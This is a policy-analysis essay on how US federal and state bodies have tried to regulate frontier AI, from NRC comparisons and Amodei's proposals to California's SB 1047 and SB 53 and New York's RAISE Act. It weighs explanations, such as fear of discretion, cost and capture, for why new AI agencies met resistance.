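A common objection to the nuclear model is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975, stopped companies from building new plants. The record offers some support for this. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, it changed its safety rules while many plants were half built, and their owners had to redo work when interest rates were high.

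But utilities had begun canceling orders for reactors several years before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. For most of the period without approvals, utilities did not apply to build any reactors. The NRC also let companies finish many of the plants under construction. The number of working reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

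Events since 2012 are better evidence, because that year the NRC licensed two reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, when their main contractor went bankrupt. Several other companies received licenses and never started building. The NRC did not stop these projects, but its requirements contributed to the cost of nuclear power, and some companies may not have applied because they expected a long and expensive review.

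The objection is therefore not a complete explanation, but a regulator as slow as the NRC would be a serious problem for AI. The NRC took about four years to review the Georgia application. A reactor's owner may be able to absorb that delay because a reactor can run for 60 years, but a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a four-year review would amount to a ban. Congress could reduce this danger by setting deadlines, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders, and by telling an AI regulator to consider a technology's benefits as well as its risks. Congress gave the NRC a similar instruction in 2024, almost 50 years after creating it.

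An AI agency modeled on an energy regulator could oversee technical standards without reviewing every model. For example, a separate nonprofit drafts reliability standards for the electrical grid with the industry's help, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of either kind of agency at will, so the agency would be less independent than Khanna's description suggests. Congress could still require bipartisan membership and long terms, but neither would protect a commissioner from dismissal for refusing to approve a model the White House favored.

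### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic opposed the Frontier Model Division in 2024 but left room for stricter rules later. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had changed his emphasis. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough," though they had seemed like all that was possible.

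In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei described a federal law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic was already following a 14-day version of this "speed limit," according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), an analyst's newsletter. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development.

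The government would therefore have the power to block training, while the company and its evaluators would provide much of the evidence. Congress would still have to decide which officials could use that power. Under the FRONTIER Act's design, it would be the Commerce Secretary, who could act only against an imminent catastrophe. Reviewing training runs in advance would require a larger permanent staff and would be closer to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

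Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture." Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Altman and Elon Musk, who lead other major AI companies, had responded favorably to his first essay on slowing development, in September.

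Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rules. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public at the time of the September essay. As with the 2023 licensing plans, fixed costs such as paying for evaluators would favor the leading companies. The speed limit would affect competition less predictably, because it would also delay Anthropic's next model and might give a rival a few months behind time to catch up.

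Unlike Sacks, Karpf mainly questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A public regulator with its own experts would partly address his concern, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks large companies will end up controlling any regulator. Such a critic would care more about who wrote the tests, who paid the evaluators and whether smaller developers had to meet the same requirements.

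### The White House's voluntary route

The Trump administration tried to get some of the same results without a law. Its June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). But by October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see it.

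On September 29, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

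| Question | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies that agree to take part | Every developer above the thresholds |
| Who checks the company? | Auditors the company hires | Auditors the company hires and, for the largest, federally licensed verifiers |
| When do checks start? | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | About a year after the bill becomes law, or later |
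| What happens if a company breaks the rules? | No penalty of its own | Up to $1 million a day for most violations |

The accord's advantage is that auditors could start work before Congress had reintroduced a bill. But the companies have to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to begin without knowing what the government expects. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write rules on verifiers' independence and methods before licensing any.

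Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they matched the companies' statements to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promised an independent audit and did not get one might be accused of misleading the public, as California accuses OpenAI of doing in its suit. State officials, rather than the White House team that negotiated the promises, would then handle enforcement under general consumer laws.

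### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the federal government still has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI. CAISI evaluates models, but no law requires developers to submit them. The FRONTIER Act and the other bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. Parekh expected the new majority to prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would remove the part of the Obernolte–Trahan bills that drew the most opposition, along with much of what industry stood to gain from them. Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he told foreign leaders in November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation." WilmerHale expected Congress to investigate AI companies more actively in 2027, which a majority in either chamber can do without the president's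 signature.

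## Why new agencies met more resistance than disclosure duties

Any law on frontier AI has to define which developers or models it covers, and that definition can soon be out of date. The table shows how three bills in California and New York handle the power to change it.

| Text | Who can change the definition | Is the change binding? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Frontier Model Division, for computing thresholds | Yes | The five-member board that supervises the division |
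| SB 1047, final text | GovOps, for computing thresholds | Yes | The nine-member board, which must approve each change |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney general, from 2027 | Yes | A court, if the change goes beyond the bill's limits |
| SB 53, as signed | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Only as a new law | Either chamber, or the governor by veto |
| New York's final law | Legislature, after advice from the DFS office | Only as a new law | Either chamber, or the governor by veto |

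In August 2024, Wiener removed the new body from SB 1047 but moved its binding power over who was covered to GovOps, an existing agency. A year later, legislators removed a similar power from SB 53, even though it would have gone to the attorney general's office, which also already existed. New York then created a new office without this power. Its statute fixes the thresholds, and the office can only recommend changes in its yearly report from 2028, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Of the five texts, only the July version of SB 1047 gave a new regulator binding power over who was covered.

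### Did new agencies meet more resistance?

Votes in the two legislatures do not show a general dislike of new agencies.

| Vote | New oversight body in the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate, May 2024 | Frontier Model Division | 32–1 |
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | Board of Frontier Models only | 48–16 |
| SB 1047, California Senate, August 2024 | Board of Frontier Models only | 30–9 |
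| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | None | 59–7 |
| SB 53, California Senate, September 2025 | None | 29–8 |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | None | 58–1 |
| RAISE Act amendments, New York Senate, 2026 | DFS office | 58–1 |

SB 53 created no agency and mostly required disclosure, yet eight senators voted against its final version (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Only one had voted against SB 1047 while it contained the division. In New York, the Senate's margin was the same with and without the office, according to the count in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Votes are a crude measure of resistance, because legislators vote on a whole bill and sponsors often settle objections before the vote. Still, these votes do not support the idea that creating an agency loses a bill many votes.

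Companies also fought disclosure duties. In July 2025, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent Wiener a letter with six headed sections, only one of which dealt with the attorney general's power to redefine a large developer. Another argued that SB 53 required companies to publish far too much detail. The groups compared publicly describing a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting its camera locations online. They also wanted to drop the separate transparency report for each new model, according to the text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

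The premise of this section is true only in a narrower form. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure duties, but no US law yet lets a public body extend a frontier AI law to more companies or clearly lets it decide how safe a model must be. Some proposals to grant these powers involved new agencies and others did not, so a good explanation has to account for the loss of the powers as well as the loss of the division.

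### Fear of open-ended discretion

One explanation is that companies could accept fixed duties but not an official who might extend them later. The best evidence is the three trade groups' July letter on SB 53, which had no new agency. The groups wrote that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law. They wanted the Legislature to keep making major policy decisions, and suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee might be a more reliable way to keep the definition current than occasional regulations.

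Legislators removed the power in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns," and Wiener described it to colleagues at a hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. The groups sent another letter that month asking for further amendments. The parts of the letter the committee published contain no objection to the new arrangement, in which the Department of Technology only advises. This suggests the original complaint was sincere, since groups looking for any reason to oppose the bill could have objected to the department's role too.

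The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had shared the concern in 2024. In its June analysis that year, the committee described the Frontier Model Division's discretion over thresholds as "considerably constrained," but still put a board above the division.

"Unfettered" was an exaggeration, because SB 53 would have required the attorney general to consider federal and international thresholds and to aim for a simple definition that outsiders could verify. The power was removed despite these and the bill's other limits, so the trade groups either did not trust the limits or did not want any official to make this decision. Other opponents gave the power less attention. BSA, an association of business software companies, mentioned it in an August letter while describing whom the bill covered, but complained in that passage that SB 53 regulated models in general instead of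 high-risk uses.

New York's law seems consistent with this explanation. The DFS office can adopt rules "as needed," in the words of IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and no trade group appears to have objected, but the office's discretion mainly concerns information, not who is covered or how safe a model must be. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Hochul had complained that the June bill was too vague. Such a complaint can be an argument for an agency as well as against one, because an office that writes rules can supply specific requirements.

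GovOps is another apparent exception, because it kept a binding power over SB 1047's thresholds after August 2024. But the power would mostly have let it exempt models, and companies have less to fear from discretion that mainly narrows a law. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act made a similar choice.

### The link to pre-harm enforcement

Anthropic argued in 2024 that California needed the division only to define unsafe conduct in advance, so that the state could punish that conduct before it caused any harm. On this view, legislators who give up enforcement before harm occurs no longer need the division.

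SB 1047 followed this pattern when the August amendments removed both the division and most pre-harm penalties. Wiener may have dropped the division because narrower enforcement left it with less to do, or he may have made two separate concessions to the same critics.

SB 53 and New York's law complicate the argument, because both allow penalties before anyone is hurt, for example when a large developer breaks its own safety plan. Each company writes its own plan, so neither state needs an agency to define safe conduct for this purpose, and a judge can compare what the company did with what it promised.

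The link is therefore between agencies and state-written safety standards, rather than between agencies and early enforcement in general. This explanation fits the design of SB 53 well and shows why Anthropic could support early penalties in 2025 after opposing them in 2024. It doesn't explain why legislators removed the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer", which concerned the law's coverage rather than its standards. It also doesn't explain New York's office, which has no state safety standard to apply.

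### Doubts about expertise

Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that California could find enough people who understood frontier models. The trade groups raised a similar objection to the attorney general's role in 2025, warning against letting "non-legislative bodies (particularly ones without subject matter expertise)" redefine the law's scope. The concern was reasonable, because a state office would have had to compete with AI companies for the same specialists, and an official who misunderstood the technology could have set a threshold that covered harmless models or missed dangerous ones.

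But California gave the work to its emergency services office and Department of Technology, and New York to a financial regulator, rather than to AI experts. In both states, legislators make the final decision about who is covered, and few of them are AI specialists. If expertise had been the main concern, legislators could have created a small, properly funded technical office. SB 69 would have been a step in that direction, adding technical staff to the Department of Justice, but it was a separate bill and SB 53 did not depend on it.

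Doubts about expertise probably strengthened the case against giving a new agency strong powers but did not decide the outcome. They may have had more effect on the federal licensing plans, since Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill started with testing and left the permanent regulator for later.

### Cost and bureaucracy

Cost is the reason that best matches what SB 1047's supporters said at the time. Calvin cited worries about overhead, and Wiener removed the division in an appropriations committee during a budget deficit. A disclosure duty is cheaper for the state because companies do most of the work. A new office is also easier to remove because the bill has to go through a committee whose job is to save money, where the sponsor can present dropping the office as a saving.

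Several details suggest that money was not the main motive, though:

- Developers' fees would have covered the division's reasonable costs, while GovOps would have depended on the state budget.
- The attorney general's power to redefine a large developer would have cost little, but legislators removed it in 2025 anyway.
- New York's act creates an office and charges large developers for its administrative costs, as BillTrack50 (2026) notes. The bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, which reviews spending, and still became law.

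The division might not have collected fees right away, because no covered model existed in June 2024. New York's assessments are a more reliable source of funding because several companies already exceed the state's thresholds. A better funding plan might have made the division easier to defend, though opponents of SB 1047 seldom complained about its cost to taxpayers.

"Bureaucracy" can also mean delay, which matters to a company that wants to release a model before its competitors do. This was a strong objection to a licensing agency but a weak one to the division, which by July 2024 could not delay a release.

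### Fear of capture

Hawley in 2023, and Lofgren and Eshoo in 2024, feared that the largest companies would gain influence over their own regulator, while Anthropic feared that officials would use the division for a political agenda. Addressing one of these problems can worsen the other. Industry members on a board can protect companies from hostile officials, but they also give the industry more influence. Letting elected officials dismiss board members at will makes the board more accountable to the public but also more exposed to politics.

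Legislators responded to the first fear by adding conflict-of-interest rules to the final version of SB 1047, which CalMatters published. But they removed the division without first trying those rules.

New York provides the clearest evidence against the idea that fear of capture explains the resistance to new agencies. Large developers will fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office will answer to a superintendent whom the governor chooses, according to the act on the New York State Senate website. Both industry and politicians could therefore put pressure on it. If fear of capture had been decisive, this office should have been one of the hardest to create, but the act passed almost unopposed.

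Similar fears arose over laws that created no new regulator. In their July 2025 letter on SB 53, the trade groups acknowledged that AI companies disagreed with each other and warned the Legislature not to give some of them a competitive advantage. The disputed points included what a transparency report should contain and whether a model's original developer should answer for changes made by others. A large company can influence how a statute settles these points without influencing an agency.

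### What theories of agency design predict

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in a 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," according to the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Moe*. In Moe's account, interest groups care about an agency's structure because it affects what the agency will do. Supporters of a law want a capable agency, but they know their opponents may one day control it, so they try to protect it with detailed instructions and limits on political interference. Opponents who cannot stop the law try to weaken the agency by dividing its authority and adding procedures. Supporters accept some of these changes to get enough votes.

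In 1970, for example, Congress gave the Labor Department the power to set workplace safety standards, assigned research to a separate institute, and created an independent commission to hear employers' appeals.

This theory predicts that opponents of the AI bills would attack the regulator's structure and that the resulting oversight would be divided and weak. The prediction about oversight was largely correct. SB 53 spreads a modest amount of work among several state bodies, and SB 1047's final version required GovOps and a separate board to agree on each regulation. The prediction about opponents was correct in 2025, when trade groups attacked the attorney general's power and legislators removed it. It was mostly wrong in 2024, when few opponents other than Anthropic paid much attention to the division proposed in SB 1047. They may have ignored its structure because they expected to defeat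 the whole bill, as they eventually did.

New York only partly fits the theory. The law's supporters probably asked for the office, as Moe would expect. But they got almost none of the protections he thought supporters would want, and opponents did not publicly try to weaken it. By the time the office became known, companies had already won large cuts to the duties it would oversee.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast studied how legislators control an agency after creating it. In 1987 they hypothesized that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Legislators cannot watch every decision and usually know less than the agency does, but they can require it to announce its plans early, so that affected groups have time to complain. They can also guarantee certain groups a part in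 the process, which political scientists call "stacking the deck," to make the agency's decisions more likely to reflect the bargain behind the law.

This theory predicts that legislators would give a regulator discretion but constrain it with procedures. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 fits that prediction closely, because the groups the division had to consult also had seats on its board. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required the attorney general to consult similar groups. But two months later legislators took back the decision entirely. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought the procedures gave them enough control.

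Research on other agencies also raises doubts about how well such procedures work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. If an AI regulator had behaved the same way, companies facing new duties would have had considerable influence over its rules, and the procedures in SB 53 might have protected them better than they expected.

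Moe argued against McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in a 1990 essay. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he emphasized that politicians are uncertain about who will hold power later and have to compromise with opponents. In California, a committee that supported SB 1047 added a board in June 2024 to control an agency it wanted to create, much as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would predict. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53, a compromise with opponents, look more like Moe's account.

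### The California Privacy Protection Agency

California already had a dedicated technology regulator, created by voters rather than by the Legislature. In November 2020, they approved Proposition 24, which established the California Privacy Protection Agency to implement and enforce the state's consumer privacy law. The agency was the first independent data protection authority in the United States, according to CPPA (2023).

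The ballot initiative avoided several obstacles that SB 1047 faced. Once it had qualified for the ballot, an appropriations committee could not remove the agency, and trade associations could not bargain for amendments. Proposition 24 provided $10 million a year for the agency and allowed the Legislature to amend the law only in ways that furthered its purpose. Moe expected an agency's supporters to seek protections like these. The initiative also had a wealthy backer, the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart, while Oldham had no funded campaign for his AI commission.

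After the vote, business groups continued to resist in court and during rulemaking. The agency completed its first regulations on March 29, 2023, more than eight months late, and planned to start enforcing them in July. CalChamber sued on March 30. It asked the court to make the agency adopt complete regulations and to block all enforcement of Proposition 24 until businesses had had 12 months to prepare (CalChamber, 2023).

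On June 30, a Sacramento judge delayed enforcement of each regulation until a year after it took effect. CalChamber had argued that it was unfair to enforce a law when businesses did not yet know the rules (*Sac Court*, 2023). The agency appealed and won on February 9, 2024, when the opinion in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (Duarte, 2024) let the state enforce the regulations immediately. The judge's delay would have ended on March 29 anyway, as MediaPost reported in *California Can Immediately Enforce Privacy Regs, Court Rules*. The delay still gave CalChamber's members about seven months before enforcement, and the group then asked the state Supreme Court to review the decision (CalChamber, 2024).

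CalChamber complained in that lawsuit that the agency had written too few rules, but later objected that the agency wanted to write too many. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency Seeks to Advance Proposed Regulations* argued that voters had given consumers a right to refuse advertising based on tracking across different businesses, but not a right to refuse all advertising based on their behavior.

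Voters had protected the agency's existence and funding, but politicians still pressed it to limit its plans for regulating automated decisions. In comments to the agency, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) quoted an April letter from Newsom asking the agency to avoid "venturing into areas beyond its mandate." The chamber also cited a February letter in which state legislators told the agency to "avoid general regulations on AI."

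The dispute partly supports the explanation based on discretion, because businesses wanted detailed rules when they were unsure what the law required and objected when they thought the agency was extending the law. But the lawsuit also sought to stop the attorney general from enforcing Proposition 24, so the new agency was not its only target. Companies might simply oppose whichever rule or enforcement date costs them the most. The comparison with frontier AI is also limited, because privacy law covers far more businesses, many of which have no stake in how the state regulates AI developers.

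### Which explanation fits best

Opposition to new agencies is hard to isolate from opposition to other provisions because legislators changed several things at once. Anthropic's view of SB 1047 improved after the August 2024 amendments, but there is no way to tell how much the removal of the Frontier Model Division contributed. The committee's list of the main ways SB 53 had narrowed by September 2025 has 13 entries, and only one is about the attorney general losing a power. CalChamber and its allies still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

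New York's Senate voted by the same margin on a bill without the office and a later one with it, but this is weak evidence of how the office affected support. The second bill also had lower penalties and no ban on unsafe releases, so senators may have been indifferent to the office, or the weaker duties may have made up for it. Only one senator had voted against the first bill, which also left almost no opposition for the changes to reduce.

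The cases are also few and closely related. Wiener wrote both California bills, Newsom decided on both, and many of the same groups lobbied on them. Hochul then used SB 53 as her model in New York. Three connected bills are not enough to clearly separate five explanations, especially when a single objection, such as Anthropic's, can involve discretion, expertise and politics. The privacy agency is a more independent case, but it was created through a different process. The federal proposals add little evidence because Congress never voted on them.

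Fear of discretion explains the resistance best, provided it means discretion to bring more companies under a law or to decide how safe a model must be. It explains why legislators took a power from the attorney general even though there was no new agency to object to and little money to save, and why companies accepted a New York office that mainly collects information. The next best explanation is the link between agencies and state safety standards. The two explanations overlap because a vague standard worries a company more if an official can later decide what it means and seek penalties before any harm occurs.

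The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for SB 53 than for SB 1047. In 2025, opponents objected in writing to a particular power, and legislators removed it to address their concerns. In 2024, Wiener and Calvin cited simplicity and overhead as the reasons for removing the division, and most opponents had not asked for its removal. Discretion may have been the deeper reason, since Anthropic and Mozilla both complained about it, but the record does not prove this. Cost better explains why the division was vulnerable in an appropriations committee than why legislators kept removing strong powers afterward.

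New York's RAISE Act 2.0 could provide a better test of whether companies object more to new regulators or to what those regulators can decide. DIGIT already exists, so a dispute over letting it limit companies' computing power would not be about creating an agency. If Tech:NYC, which praised DIGIT in January 2026, opposed the new power mainly because it gave officials discretion, that would strengthen the case that discretion matters more.
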